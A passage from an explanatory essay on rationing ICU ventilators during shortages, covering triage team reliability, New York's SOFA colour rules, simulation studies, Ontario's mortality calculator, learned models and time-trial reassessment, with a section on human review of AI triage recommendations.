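Three of the cases appeared twice with trivial changes, such as changing a retired bus driver to a retired bricklayer. The doctors' first and second ratings of survival in these cases agreed with a kappa of about 0.5 to 0.57. Individual doctors were therefore only moderately consistent with themselves, though more so than with one another. Bushuven and colleagues concluded that hospitals should avoid triage by a single rater whenever possible. They cite German recommendations to use at least two experienced physicians and a nurse.

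The figures of 0.25 for single doctors in Germany and 0.53 for teams in Washington are not comparable, so they don't show that teams are twice as reliable. The German study used an ordinary kappa for survival, which gives no credit for near misses, and its doctors worked with different cases, forms and categories. It found that single doctors disagreed, which is a reason to try teams, but it included no teams and so can't show that they would do better.

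Doctors working alone have done better on other tasks. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, nine physicians each ranked 40 written cases for ordinary admission to intensive care. Their median agreement with a reference standard was 0.62. Some of the disagreement in Germany may therefore come from what the doctors had to predict, or from how the researchers defined the ratings, rather than from doctors working alone.

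Raters can agree fairly well on average and still disagree widely about particular patients. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* tested a scale for sorting patients before they reach a hospital. Agreement was 0.60 on a measure similar to kappa, yet the raters spread nine of the 30 cases across all four levels of urgency. A hospital that tests its triage officers should check which cases they disagree on as well as their overall agreement.

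A group can improve on its members' judgment if they make different mistakes and are willing to speak up, but it helps little if they all make the same mistake. One of the German cases involved a 61-year-old pharmacist with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that paralyzes the body. He wanted to live so that he could finish his writing on a computer he controlled with his eyes. Some doctors rated his prospects for making his own decisions as poor, although nothing in the case suggested that his mind was affected. Bushuven and colleagues warn that a team could make the same error, and its agreement would make the mistaken judgment look sounder.

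### What a separate decider can't see

For *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (2022), Butler, Webster and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had served on the Washington teams. Several missed being able to look at the patient. One critical care physician described glancing through a room's window and forming an impression: "They look good or they don't look good." The physician couldn't say what prompted these impressions but noticed when they were missing. Another participant "felt pretty blind" with a patient whose chances were middling.

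*The German Version of the Manchester Triage System and Its Quality Criteria*, a study of emergency department triage, notes that research based on written cases leaves out what a nurse picks up from a patient's speech and manner. With live patients, the researchers found almost perfect agreement between the nurses and an expert. But those nurses were judging urgency with an established scale, which is a different task from predicting who will survive weeks of intensive care.

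Seeing the patient may give triage teams information about survival, but it also reveals the patient's race, weight and disability, which is why the planners wanted to prevent it. None of these studies measured whether seeing the patient makes predictions more accurate. Teams still imagined the patients they couldn't see. An ethicist noticed that their team had assumed its first patient was a man, although the form did not give the patient's sex.

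Triage officers and committees also depend on whoever fills in the form. One physician in the interviews didn't know who that was and wanted to be sure the person was skilled enough to read a medical record. In the guidebook, the Washington State Department of Health recommends that a member of the treating team fill in the form, because doing so requires knowing the patient's history and response to treatment.

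This brings the bedside doctor's judgment back into the decision. Suppose two patients have the same illness, age and lung injury, but one doctor reports improvement and the other reports the expected course. The triage team could reasonably place the first patient in a higher category, since response to treatment is one of the two things it must consider. The guidebook lets the treating team decide how to assess that response and forbids it to use scores such as SOFA, so the patients may be placed in different categories only because their doctors judge differently.

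New York wanted attending physicians to be free to advocate for their patients, which gives them a reason to describe those patients hopefully, even without lying. In the simulations, even people with no connection to the patients tended to choose the more optimistic category when they were unsure, and some caught themselves arguing for the best conceivable outcome. This may help explain why the teams failed to predict so many of the deaths. If the doctor who fills in the form and the team that reads it are both optimistic, more patients will land in the top categories and tiebreakers will decide more cases.

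Washington's plan has some protection against bad forms. An oversight committee audits them, paying special attention to anything clinicians write in their own words. The triage team can also report that it can't set a priority until someone clarifies the form. But the team can't ask the treating doctor about the case, and the form may be up to a day old when the team reads it, long enough for a patient in intensive care to change a great deal. A better compromise might be to let the team put factual questions to a bedside nurse through its record keeper, who could leave out anything that would identify the patient.

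The interviews also suggest that separating the roles mostly shifts the distress of triage from bedside doctors to the people who do the triage. Participants agreed that bedside doctors needed protection but expected the triage role to be painful, and one ethicist compared it to battlefield triage. Two features of Washington's design seemed to help. The team estimated patients' chances of survival, as its members did in their ordinary work, and left the allocation to someone else. It also decided as a group, and one emergency physician described feeling relieved when the group came close to a consensus.

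That relief also weakens accountability. When one person writes the form, a group ranks the patient and a third party assigns the bed, each can feel that someone else made the decision. One critical care physician was glad not to know how many beds were left, because it would have been hard not to keep count while placing people in the red category. That is a good reason to keep the number from the team, but withholding it also means that the people with the most clinical knowledge don't face the result of their ranking.

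Participants disagreed about how useful the ethicist was. One physician found the ethicist almost superfluous, as New York's Task Force might have predicted. Others said that the ethicist made them explain their reasoning, asked whether a patient's age mattered, and reminded them how they had ranked a similar patient earlier. These tasks require little medical knowledge and may keep a committee from deferring to its most senior doctor.

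### Reviewers who see only what an AI system shows them

Suppose an AI system recommends which of two patients should get an intensive care bed, and a senior clinician from outside the unit has to approve the recommendation. Like a triage officer, the clinician is not treating either patient. But the clinician relies on a summary that the same system wrote, so the review is not independent of the system. If the system has overlooked a note that one patient needed much less oxygen overnight, the summary will describe a patient who is not improving, and the recommendation will seem to follow from it.

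Washington's triage teams are in a somewhat better position than a reviewer who relies on an AI system to choose which facts to present. The teams rely on a form someone else completes, but that person is a clinician and the questions are the same for every patient. The AI system can leave out a fact that would have changed the reviewer's mind, without anyone intending it.

Adding more reviewers would not solve this. Three clinicians who read the same faulty summary may agree completely, and the hospital could not learn from their agreement whether the summary was right.

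A hospital could instead fix a short list of facts for each type of decision and take them directly from monitors and laboratory records, bypassing the system that makes the recommendation. For something the records may miss, such as whether the patient looks worse than an hour ago, the reviewer could call a nurse at the bedside. That call might take longer than the 102 seconds a triage team typically spent on a whole case, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be hard to reverse. The reviewer also needs to be able to answer "I can't tell," as Washington's teams can. The hospital would have to decide beforehand what happens to the patient in the meantime, so that this answer doesn't cause an unplanned delay.

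A hospital could use Butler and colleagues' method to test whether such a reviewer adds anything. It would give reviewers past cases with known outcomes and insert errors into some of the system's summaries. If reviewers approve the faulty recommendations about as often as the sound ones, they need better access to the facts before the hospital relies on them in an emergency.

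## Scoring rules fixed in advance

Most triage plans set out a method for ranking patients beforehand, so that different committees would rank the same patients alike and anyone could check the result later. New York's method is mostly addition, so it is easy to follow by hand. Researchers have applied it to the records of thousands of patients, with rather disappointing results.

### From measurements to a color

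The SOFA score rates each of six organ systems from 0 (working normally) to 4 (failing badly). The table shows both ends of each scale in the 2015 guidelines of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law.

| Organ system | What staff measure | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to the share of oxygen in the air supplied (mmHg) | Over 400 | Under 100 |
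| Blood clotting | Platelets (thousands per microliter) | Over 150 | Under 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Under 1.2 | Over 12 |
| Blood pressure | Pressure, and the drugs needed to keep it up | Not low | High doses of drugs such as norepinephrine |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (3 to 15) | 15 | Under 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Under 1.2 | Over 5 |

Before anyone uses the score, the attending physician checks for exclusion criteria, the almost immediately fatal conditions that rule a patient out. These include some kinds of cardiac arrest, such as one that nobody witnessed or that keeps recurring. They also include irreversible low blood pressure that doesn't respond to fluids and drugs, brain injuries that leave no movement in response to pain, and burns with a predicted survival of 10 percent or less. Any other condition that is just as deadly also counts.

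The committee then gives each patient a color:

- Red, the highest priority, is for a SOFA score of 7 or less, or failure of a single organ.
- Yellow is for a score of 8 to 11.
- Blue is for a score above 11 or any exclusion criterion. These patients get a ventilator only if nobody else needs it.
- Green is for patients who can do without a ventilator.

The committee runs a new lottery among adults of the same color each time a ventilator becomes free. The Task Force did not want committees to look for finer differences, because a patient with a score of 5 is not reliably more likely to survive than one with a 6. A child goes ahead of an adult who is about as likely to survive.

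The Task Force tried to keep quality-of-life judgments out of the rule. It dropped an earlier exclusion for metastatic cancer with a poor prognosis, partly because doctors would interpret that wording differently. Florida and Utah excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, but New York did not. A patient who refuses CPR may still want a ventilator, and the order is not a prediction of survival.

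The Task Force knew SOFA had weaknesses. Studies of patients with H1N1 influenza had suggested that the score might not predict individual outcomes well, and a short-staffed laboratory might not return the blood test results in time. But the score was simple and used only clinical measurements, so the Task Force's clinical advisers decided to keep it until someone developed a better tool.

Even so, the rule leaves some room for judgment. Walsh and colleagues could not program two of the exclusion criteria, irreversible low blood pressure and the catch-all, when they turned New York's guidelines into code for their 2026 simulation platform. In a real shortage, a doctor would have to decide whether either one applied.

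### Three patients and two ventilators

Suppose three patients need ventilators and a hospital has two. Ms. A is 66 and has metastatic cancer. Mr. B, 50, and Ms. C, 40, were healthy until they caught pneumonia. Their triage points follow New York's scale.

| | Ms. A | Mr. B | Ms. C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Blood clotting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Liver | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 3 | 0 |
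| Brain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kidneys | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SOFA score | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| New York's color | Red | Yellow | Red |
| Points under a Maryland proposal | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 | 1 |

Under New York's guidelines, Ms. A and Ms. C get the ventilators because they are both red. Mr. B has to wait.

The last row uses a 2019 proposal from Maryland, as Walsh and colleagues programmed it. It gives 1 point for a SOFA score of up to 8, 2 points for 9 to 11, 3 for 12 to 14 and 4 for anything higher. It adds 4 points for a severe illness such as metastatic cancer, and patients with the fewest points have priority. Ms. C still gets a ventilator, but the other one now goes to Mr. B.

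Both results follow from the rules. New York counts only survival of the present illness, which favors Ms. A because her organs are in better shape than Mr. B's. The Maryland proposal also counts how long patients are likely to live afterwards, so Ms. A's cancer outweighs her better score.

Near a cutoff, a small difference in one blood test can determine whether a patient has any chance of a ventilator. If Mr. B's kidneys were normal, his SOFA score would be 7 and he would be coded red. New York's committee would then hold a lottery among all three patients, giving each a two-in-three chance.

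Some policies also adjust for things other than illness. In the simulated version of the University of Pittsburgh's policy, a severe illness adds 4 points, while having an essential job and living in a disadvantaged neighborhood each take off 1. The University of California's policy adds 2 points for a less severe condition, such as kidney failure that requires dialysis, and takes off 2 for pregnancy. The size of each adjustment is partly a choice about values, because no study of survival could show that an essential job should offset a quarter of a severe illness.

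### How well the rules predicted survival

Different scoring rules can also give lowest priority to different patients. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied New York's guidelines and another set to 40,439 intensive care admissions of patients without COVID-19. One set put 4.3 percent of admissions in its lowest-priority category and the other put 8.9 percent there, so more than half of the larger group ranked higher under the first set. The researchers concluded that the two sets picked out substantially different people. The lowest-priority patients had spent only two or three days on a ventilator, so refusing them would have freed little ventilator time.

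The more important question is whether high-priority patients survive more often. Two studies of closely related rules gave quite different answers. *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* (2009) tested Ontario's draft protocol, on which New York based its own, using past patients from two busy intensive care units when there was no pandemic. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020 COVID-19 Surge*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) applied New York's rule to COVID-era patients whom doctors had ventilated. The table shows how many patients survived, by their color at the first assessment.

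| Color | Ontario protocol, before the pandemic | New York rule, spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 93.7% | 40.2% |
| Yellow | 62.5% | 31.1% |
| Blue | 24.6% | 22.5% |

In the Ontario study, the colors separated patients very well. In New York, red and blue differed significantly, but yellow was not clearly different from either. The studies differ in their patients as well as their dates, since many of the Ontario patients were less sick than people on ventilators. Still, red patients in New York were more likely to die than to live, so a color may help a committee predict survival much less in a new disease than it did before.

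Ontario's written rule did not make triage decisions easy either. The triage officers were confident or very confident in only 68.4 percent of their scores, and 54.9 percent of cases needed arbitration.

Some of the trouble in New York came from missing data. Walsh and colleagues assumed that any organ without a recorded measurement was normal, as other researchers have done and a hurried hospital might do. About 31 percent of the red patients lacked at least three of the six measurements, and only 20 percent of those patients survived, about the same share as among blue patients. By subtraction, roughly half of the other red patients survived. The rule therefore gave top priority to some very sick people because nobody had recorded how sick they were.

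The researchers also had to fill gaps in New York's charts before a computer could apply them. One was a score of exactly 7, which they read the chart as leaving out, although a footnote elsewhere in the guidelines treats it as red. A committee that discovered such a gap during a surge would have to settle it on the spot. (Most of the rationing in this simulation came from repeated scoring during time trials, which caused problems of its own.)

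Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) compared several triage rules on the same patients in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*. They used 3,707 admissions to hospitals around Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. They scored each patient only once, and assumed that there was one ventilator for every two patients and that everyone who went without one died. In reality, there were enough ventilators for everyone, and 72.6 percent of the patients survived.

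| Rule | Survival | Extra lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 36.3% | – |
| Maryland (2021 version) | 37.1% | 8.5 |
| New York | 37.6% | 13.1 |
| Exact SOFA score | 38.0% | 16.7 |
| Colorado (2020 version) | 38.9% | 26.3 |
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 39.2% | 29.1 |

New York's rule did only slightly better than a lottery because it usually produced ties, which were settled by lottery. Of the 3,707 admissions, 86 percent had a SOFA score of 7 or less, so two patients picked at random would fall into the same category about three times out of four. The Task Force had decided not to rely on small differences in the score. Using the exact score would have broken many of those ties and, it seems, saved a few more people.

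The best rule in this simulation raised survival by only about three percentage points, while the shortage lowered it by more than 33. A hospital will probably save more people by finding a few more ventilators, and the staff to run them, than by improving its formula. The results come from one region and leave out reassessment, which most plans include, so the ranking could change elsewhere.

Hospitals can also calculate SOFA scores differently. Rochester's record system used the worst value for each organ in the previous 24 hours, whereas Walsh and colleagues' 2026 platform used the values measured closest to 10 a.m. Wunsch and colleagues found that using the worst value changed patients' scores. For two hospitals to apply a rule the same way, it must specify the time of measurement as well as the cutoffs.

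### Who loses under a SOFA-based rule

SOFA measures how well each organ is working, regardless of why it is failing. A patient with long-standing kidney disease can therefore have up to 4 points before the new illness adds any. New York stopped excluding dialysis patients, but its scoring can still lower their priority. A patient with severe lung failure (4 points) and healthy kidneys is red, while one with the same lungs and a creatinine level above 5 has 8 points and is yellow. The Task Force noticed a similar problem for people who already live on a ventilator. They would start with 4 points for their lungs, so whatever brought them to the hospital could add only 3 more if they were to stay red.

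This worry also applies to race. According to Herington and colleagues, Colorado changed its version of SOFA in 2021 to reduce racial bias attributed to the creatinine measurement.

The evidence on race is mixed. Wunsch and colleagues found that both sets of guidelines put a slightly higher share of non-White patients in the lowest category. In a 2023 simulation, Walsh and colleagues found that New York's rule did not worsen existing disparities overall, but this is less reassuring because they did not know the race of 32 percent of the patients. In Rochester, New York's rule gave ventilators to 50.4 percent of Black patients, 51.1 percent of Hispanic patients and 50.0 percent of White patients.

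Herington and colleagues' result contradicts an earlier simulation that used only COVID-19 patients. Their Black and Hispanic patients were younger than the White patients and had slightly lower SOFA scores when doctors put them on ventilators. So whether a SOFA-based rule disadvantages a group seems to depend on who is in the hospital at the time, and one study isn't enough to show that a rule is fair everywhere. These studies also leave out people who never reached intensive care.

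Making the rule more accurate does not necessarily make it fairer. Putting the youngest first saved the most lives in Rochester, but it gave ventilators to 64.8 percent of Hispanic patients and 46.6 percent of White patients. Compared with a lottery, the youngest-first rule saved only 4.4 more White patients per thousand, while New York's rule saved 13.5 more. Rules that saved more lives also tended to spread the benefit less equally. An age rule also denies many older people a chance at a ventilator because of their age alone, which many people would reject however many lives it saved.

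Disability advocates in the United States objected mainly to rules that lowered a patient's priority because of an existing illness. The civil rights office of the US health department formally responded to their complaints. In 2022, it issued updated guidance, and several states revised their plans to comply with federal anti-discrimination rules, as Walsh and colleagues recount in their 2026 paper. They note that many of the adjustments they simulated may face similar objections, especially where a plan does not estimate each patient's own chance of leaving the hospital alive. Under the Maryland proposal, for example, Ms. A gets 4 extra points for her diagnosis, regardless of her own chance of surviving the pneumonia.

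People who defend a single survival criterion argue that it protects patients from judgments about whose life is better. James Downar, a palliative and critical care physician who co-wrote Ontario's protocol, told Global News that "the only criterion in the triage plan is mortality risk." On this view, valuing all lives equally means trying to save as many as possible. New York's Task Force likewise warned that existing biases in health care could grow if committees compared patients with the same triage color.

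This is a good argument against leaving the choice to bedside clinicians. The Minnesota clinician who chose a patient of about 50 over an 80-year-old did not have to apply any rule or give a reason that others could test. But a survival criterion can't remove bias already in the measurements, and a flaw in a state's rule affects every hospital that uses it. Yet people can find and fix such a flaw, as Colorado tried to do with creatinine. They would have a much harder time finding a pattern in thousands of private judgments.

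### Asking the public before and during an emergency

*Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (2024) identifies getting the most benefit from scarce resources and treating patients equally as the two main values behind triage protocols. Doctors have no special authority to decide how to trade one off against the other, which is a reason to ask the public.

New York's Task Force held 13 focus groups around the state in 2011, well before COVID-19. It used them and its own analysis to expand parts of the guidelines and explain its reasoning more fully. It also praised Minnesota's especially extensive effort to consult the public. Despite this consultation, New York's rules were not well known, and in 2020 the governor himself said there was no protocol.

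Ontario started later and under much more pressure. Officials feared scenes like those in Italy and New York and quickly sent hospitals a draft protocol, according to the Bioethics Table (2021), the province's advisory group of physicians and bioethicists. The province did not need the protocol in the first wave, but news of the draft spread, and on April 8, 2020, more than 200 disability organizations signed an open letter calling it discriminatory.

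This chronology comes from *A Deeply Troubling Issue of Life and Death* (2021), a report by the AODA Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for accessibility for Ontarians with disabilities. The Bioethics Table met disability advocates that summer, and the government withdrew the draft in October. At another meeting in December, advocates complained that they'd been given too little time to read the new proposal. Andrew Baker, who led the province's critical care command center, seemed to see merit in their concerns but said in effect that a new approach would have to wait until after the pandemic.

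Baker's answer is understandable, since hospitals needed some plan that winter. It also shows why the timing of consultation matters. Once an emergency begins, officials can agree with an objection and still feel unable to act on it.

### Ontario's online calculator

In January 2021, Ontario sent hospitals a new protocol and held an online seminar to train doctors to use it. The AODA Alliance learned from the seminar about a website called the Short Term Mortality Risk Calculator. According to CTV News, programmers at Hamilton Health Sciences, a hospital network, had built this digital version of a paper form as part of the province's COVID-19 response.

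A doctor entered the patient's age and medical conditions, and the calculator returned scores to help estimate the chance that the patient would die within a year. The conditions included severe trauma, burns, cardiac arrest, metastatic cancer, stroke and liver failure. What the result meant for the patient depended on how bad the shortage was:

| Triage level | Hospitals could refuse critical care if the risk of death within a year was |
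|---|---|
| 1 | Over 80% |
| 2 | Over 50% |
| 3 | About 30% or more |

A patient with an estimated risk of 55 percent would therefore be eligible at level 1 but not at level 2. If that estimate were six points too high, the error would exclude a patient who should have been eligible at level 2. Ontario also estimated risk over a much longer period than New York did.

Critics objected to the criteria as well as to the software. For patients over 65 with a progressive disease, the protocol used the Clinical Frailty Scale. Doctors had to ask whether the person could do 11 everyday tasks without help, such as dressing, shopping and managing money. The AODA Alliance called this disability discrimination because it counts against people who live well with assistance. Its chair, David Lepofsky, also pointed to another scale in the tool, which had a grade for people who are "completely disabled"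 and confined to a bed or chair.

The Alliance also had no indication that anyone had successfully tested the calculator in practice or that outside experts had reviewed it. It warned that doctors might come to feel that the calculator was making the decision and that they were less responsible for it. Patients had no quick way to appeal. The Ontario Human Rights Commission told the health minister it was concerned about potentially discriminatory content and the lack of public input.

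Andrea Frolic, an ethicist at Hamilton Health Sciences who helped design the calculator, replied that it was a last resort, was "not driving the clinical decision," and would be used by doctors to check their own judgment. She said that the criteria came from medical research around the world and that every patient got the same assessment, which should reduce bias. Doctors filling out the form were also to count frailty only when it was part of a progressive illness, not an ongoing condition.

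That instruction answers part of the complaint, because a doctor who followed it would not count a stable disability as frailty. But someone with a progressive disease could still lose priority for having needed help with shopping for 20 years, even if that need was a poor guide to their chance of dying that year. Drawing criteria from published research also doesn't show that the whole tool works. To test that, someone would have to apply the tool to past patients and see how many of those above each threshold had died within a year.

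The designers also described the calculator's role in different ways. Frolic called it a check on the doctor's judgment, but Downar told doctors at the seminar that they could enter some clinical information and "it will give you the answer." The software could serve either purpose, but it works as a check only if doctors make their own estimate first. A hospital could require them to write that estimate down before they see the result.

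In a later account of the framework, Downar and colleagues (2022) described a long consultation with diverse participants and reported that other jurisdictions had adopted the framework with some changes. The consultation did take place, but doctors received the calculator before the public had heard of it.

### Learned models and hand-computed scores

Ontario's calculator was software that applied rules written by people. A learned model's rules come instead from patterns in the records of past patients. A triage plan could use such a model in place of SOFA because it might predict survival better.

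*Identification of Variable Importance for Predictions of Mortality From COVID-19* (2021) tested this approach on data from Ontario. Its best model, which combines many small decision trees, used patients' age, illnesses and place of residence, along with census data for their area. It reached an AUC of 0.956. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

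That impressive result doesn't show that the model would beat SOFA in a ventilator shortage. Telling a healthy 25-year-old with COVID-19 from a frail 90-year-old is fairly easy. Triage committees have the much harder task of choosing between people who are all sick enough to need a ventilator. The simpler methods in the study did almost as well. Logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted factors much as SOFA adds up points, had an AUC above 0.948.

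A fair test would run a learned model and the written rules on the same patients during the same shortage. Walsh and colleagues' 2026 platform could run such a test, but none of its eight strategies is a learned model. Herington and colleagues mention a simulation in which researchers trained a model to prioritize critical care beds, but the simulation did not assess the published triage protocols. Newer models may well predict much better than those of 2021, but a triage plan needs more than accuracy.

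Learned models are also sensitive to changes over time. In the Ontario study, the date of a person's test was the second most important predictor of death, after age, probably because treatment, testing and the virus itself changed during the pandemic. A model trained on data from the first wave can keep producing confident estimates in the third, even when they are no longer accurate. Even simple scores need testing in new places. *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* (2021), which tested a British score on Ontario patients, warns that many COVID-19 prediction tools were based on small groups or had inadequate validation.

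A hand-computed score can also go out of date, as the poor survival of New York's red patients suggests, because its cutoffs stay the same while the risk at a given score changes. A learned model should be easier to keep up to date because hospitals can retrain it on recent patients. But retraining changes the rule, so two patients with identical measurements could get different priorities a week apart. Someone would need to approve each new version and be able to explain why the old one was no longer good enough.

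SOFA's clearest advantage is that people can check it. If Mr. B's family thinks the committee made a mistake, a doctor can compare six measurements with the table and add up the points in a minute or two. If the laboratory mixed up his creatinine result, correcting it moves him from yellow to red, and everyone can see why. Staff can also check a learned model's inputs and run it again, but they can't easily judge whether it weighed those inputs sensibly. The Ontario researchers used SHAP values, which estimate how much each factor contributed to a prediction. These can reveal that a model relied on something odd, but not whether it was right to do so.

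Replacing a score with a prediction can also make the whole policy harder to study. The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 revision replaced SOFA and the list of other illnesses with estimates of each patient's risk of death. The change may have been fairer to individual patients and was closer to what the civil rights office wanted. But Walsh and colleagues could not turn the estimates into code, so they simulated the older scoring.

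Another question is which facts a model may use. The Ontario model used census data, and people from poor neighborhoods may well die more often. A triage plan built on such a model could therefore give them lower priority, whereas Pittsburgh's policy gave them higher priority. Removing the neighborhood data might not help much if other inputs carry the same information. Anyone can debate SOFA's six inputs one at a time, so the argument over creatinine could lead to a specific change.

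Past decisions can also distort the training records. If doctors often stopped treatment early for patients with dementia, those patients would have died more often, and a model might treat dementia as a stronger sign of poor survival than it is. In their 2026 simulation, Walsh and colleagues did not separate patients who came off a ventilator because they recovered from those whose treatment ended with palliative care. A developer would need to make that distinction before training a model on such records.

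A hospital could use both methods for urgent recommendations from an AI system. It would approve one version of the model in advance, with a public list of permitted inputs, and test it regularly on recent patients. The reviewer would see each recommendation next to a simple score that staff had calculated from the original measurements. If the two roughly agreed, the reviewer could act quickly. If the model gave low priority to a patient with a SOFA score of 4, the reviewer would have a specific reason to stop and look for the cause. Disagreement would not prove the model wrong, since SOFA is a weak predictor, and agreement could reflect an error in a measurement that both the model and the score used. But comparing them would give the reviewer a quick, independent way to decide which cases to examine in the few minutes available.

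## Scheduled reassessment and withdrawal of ventilators

A score from the first day is a weak basis for a committee's decision, as the poor survival of New York's red patients showed. The guidelines therefore let the committee give a patient a ventilator for a time trial, then reassess once it can see how the patient has responded. But if the committee then gives the ventilator to someone else, the first patient will probably die.

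### How a time trial works

New York schedules reassessments at 48 hours, at 120 hours and every 48 hours after that. About two-thirds of comparable guidelines use the same schedule, according to Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues in *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* (2022). New York's committee considers both the current SOFA score and its change since the last assessment. The table shows the rule as these researchers interpreted it after filling some gaps in the state's charts.

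| Assessment | Red or yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red: 7 or less. Yellow: 8 to 11 | Over 11 |
| 48 hours | Red: 11 or less and falling. Yellow: 7 or less and unchanged | Over 11, rising, or unchanged at 8 to 11 |
| 120 hours | Red: 7 or less, down by at least 3. Yellow: 7 or less, down by 1 or 2 | Over 7, rising or unchanged |
| Every 48 hours after that | 7 or less and falling | Over 7, rising or unchanged |

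Blue patients keep their ventilators unless someone with a higher priority needs one. In the version that Walsh and colleagues programmed for their 2026 platform, ventilators go first each day to patients who are between assessments. A patient therefore doesn't lose the ventilator because of one bad night, since the committee reallocates it only after a scheduled assessment.

Suppose Mr. D has COVID-19 pneumonia and a SOFA score of 6, with 4 points for his lungs and 2 for his kidneys. He is red, the top priority, so he gets a ventilator. At 48 hours his score is still 6, which moves him to yellow. At 120 hours it is 6 again and he moves to blue, although he is no sicker than when he was red. If there are too few ventilators for everyone, a lottery decides whether he or another blue patient loses one, even though some of the others have scores above 11.

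Whether a patient is improving can count for more than how sick they are. A woman whose score fell from 11 to 10 by 48 hours would be classed as red at that point, ahead of Mr. D.

The schedule makes more sense for an illness that resolves quickly. Patients in the pre-pandemic study by Wunsch and colleagues spent a median of 1.94 days on a ventilator. Among the 884 COVID-19 patients in the 2022 study by Walsh and colleagues, the median was 10.2 days. A COVID-19 patient who is no better on the fifth day may be following the usual course of the disease.

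### New York's rule on the patients of spring 2020

In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran the guideline, including its reassessments, 10,000 times on the records of one hospital system. Everyone in the study had actually received a ventilator. The system had 263 ventilators before the pandemic, and the simulated crisis began on March 31, 2020, once patients needed more than 250. Two weeks earlier, patients had been using 28 percent of the supply.

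The simulated crisis lasted 15 days. On average, 164 of the 674 patients lost a ventilator or never got one, and 94.8 percent of this rationing came after a time trial. A patient's initial triage color directly decided very few cases, although much of the public argument over triage rules focused on it.

In reality, 44.4 percent of the patients whom the rule would have left without a ventilator survived, compared with 34.8 percent of those who would have received a reallocated one. The rule therefore seems to move ventilators toward patients with a worse chance of survival, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06). The reassessments did worse than the initial triage, since 45.8 percent of the patients who would have lost a ventilator later survived, compared with 23.1 percent of those who would have been refused one at the start.

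Many of the patients who lost a ventilator resembled Mr. D. According to the abstract of *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, 43.1 percent of the patients rationed after a time trial had spent at least seven days on a ventilator and had a favorable score that had not improved. An estimated 60.6 percent of this group would have survived if they had kept their ventilators. The body of the paper gives 45.5 percent for a wider group that includes scores of 8 to 11, with the same survival rate. Either way, these patients' chance of survival was higher than the 40.2 percent for a newly arrived red patient.

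The rule treats a lack of improvement as a sign that the ventilator isn't helping. But a patient who is alive after a week with a low score has already outlived many who started treatment at the same time, and the rule puts that patient in the same lottery as people whose organs are failing.

Missing measurements can also distort the comparison between two scores. The simulation treats missing measurements as normal, so a stable patient could seem to have worsened if staff skipped a test at one assessment and ran it at the next. About half of the daily records lacked at least one of the six measurements. The brain score was often missing, perhaps because brain function is hard to assess in patients on paralyzing drugs, which 41.8 percent of the patients received during the crisis.

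A one-for-one comparison of survival rates leaves out how long each patient needs the ventilator. A patient who has been on one for a week may need it for weeks more, and several new patients might recover on the same machine in that time. This is an argument for the rule, but it is weaker here because about 85 percent of the patients had tested positive for COVID-19 and many of the new ones would also have needed a ventilator for a long time.

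### When to make the first check

The 2022 study by Walsh and colleagues tested the rule under even harsher conditions. It assumed that every patient who moved into the blue triage category would lose their ventilator, however many were available. By the 11th day, 742 of the 884 patients would have lost a ventilator or been refused one. Of the 360 patients who actually survived, only 65 would have survived under the rule. The table shows how the error grew with time.

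| Assessment | Patients assessed | Turned blue | Share of blue patients who survived in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 884 | 121 | 25.6% |
| Day 2 | 678 | 404 | 33.7% |
| Day 5 | 226 | 162 | 46.3% |
| Day 7 | 56 | 49 | 69.4% |

By day 7, most of the people losing ventilators under the rule would have lived. When the researchers moved the first reassessment from day 2 to day 5 and delayed the later ones to match, the number of simulated survivors rose 49.2 percent, from 65 to about 97. This doesn't prove that longer trials save more lives overall, because the model leaves out the people waiting for ventilators, who would have to wait longer.

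*Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)* also tested the rule, on a random sample of 205 patients from three hospitals in New York City. Under the rule, hospitals would have refused or withdrawn ventilators for 117 of them, of whom 28, or 24 percent, survived. That is well below the 44.4 percent in the 2023 simulation, so the size of the error seems to depend on the patients and on how researchers model the shortage.

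All of this evidence comes from simulations. Walsh and colleagues know of one documented case in which New York City doctors used the guidelines to ration a ventilator in spring 2020, and the doctors based their decision on the exclusion criteria, not a time trial.

### Dividing the blue category

In their 2023 paper, Walsh and colleagues proposed a small change that would divide blue patients by their current score. Patients still above 11 after a time trial would lose their ventilators first. Next would be patients with scores of 8 to 11 after a trial, together with new arrivals above 11. Patients like Mr. D would lose their ventilators last.

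Under the revision, 25.3 percent of the patients who went without a ventilator would have survived with one, down from 44.4 percent. But the number who went without rose from about 164 to 188. The original rule had left some ventilators with patients who soon died, which freed the machines without anyone withdrawing them. Multiplying the rates by the number of patients shows that potential survivors who went without fell from about 73 to 47. Luck also mattered less, since the same 81 patients went without in every run.

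The revision seems clearly better than the original, but the researchers designed it after seeing where the original failed and then tested it on the same patients. It may do less well in another hospital or with another disease. It also doesn't reduce the number of withdrawals. Under the original rule, a committee would have had to take ventilators from as many as 29 patients in one day, and the researchers worried that an overstretched hospital might not have the staff to do this.

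### Eight strategies on the same records

The eight strategies on the 2026 platform from Walsh and colleagues treat patients who already have a ventilator very differently.

| Strategy | When a patient could lose a ventilator |
|---|---|
| First-come, first-served | Never |
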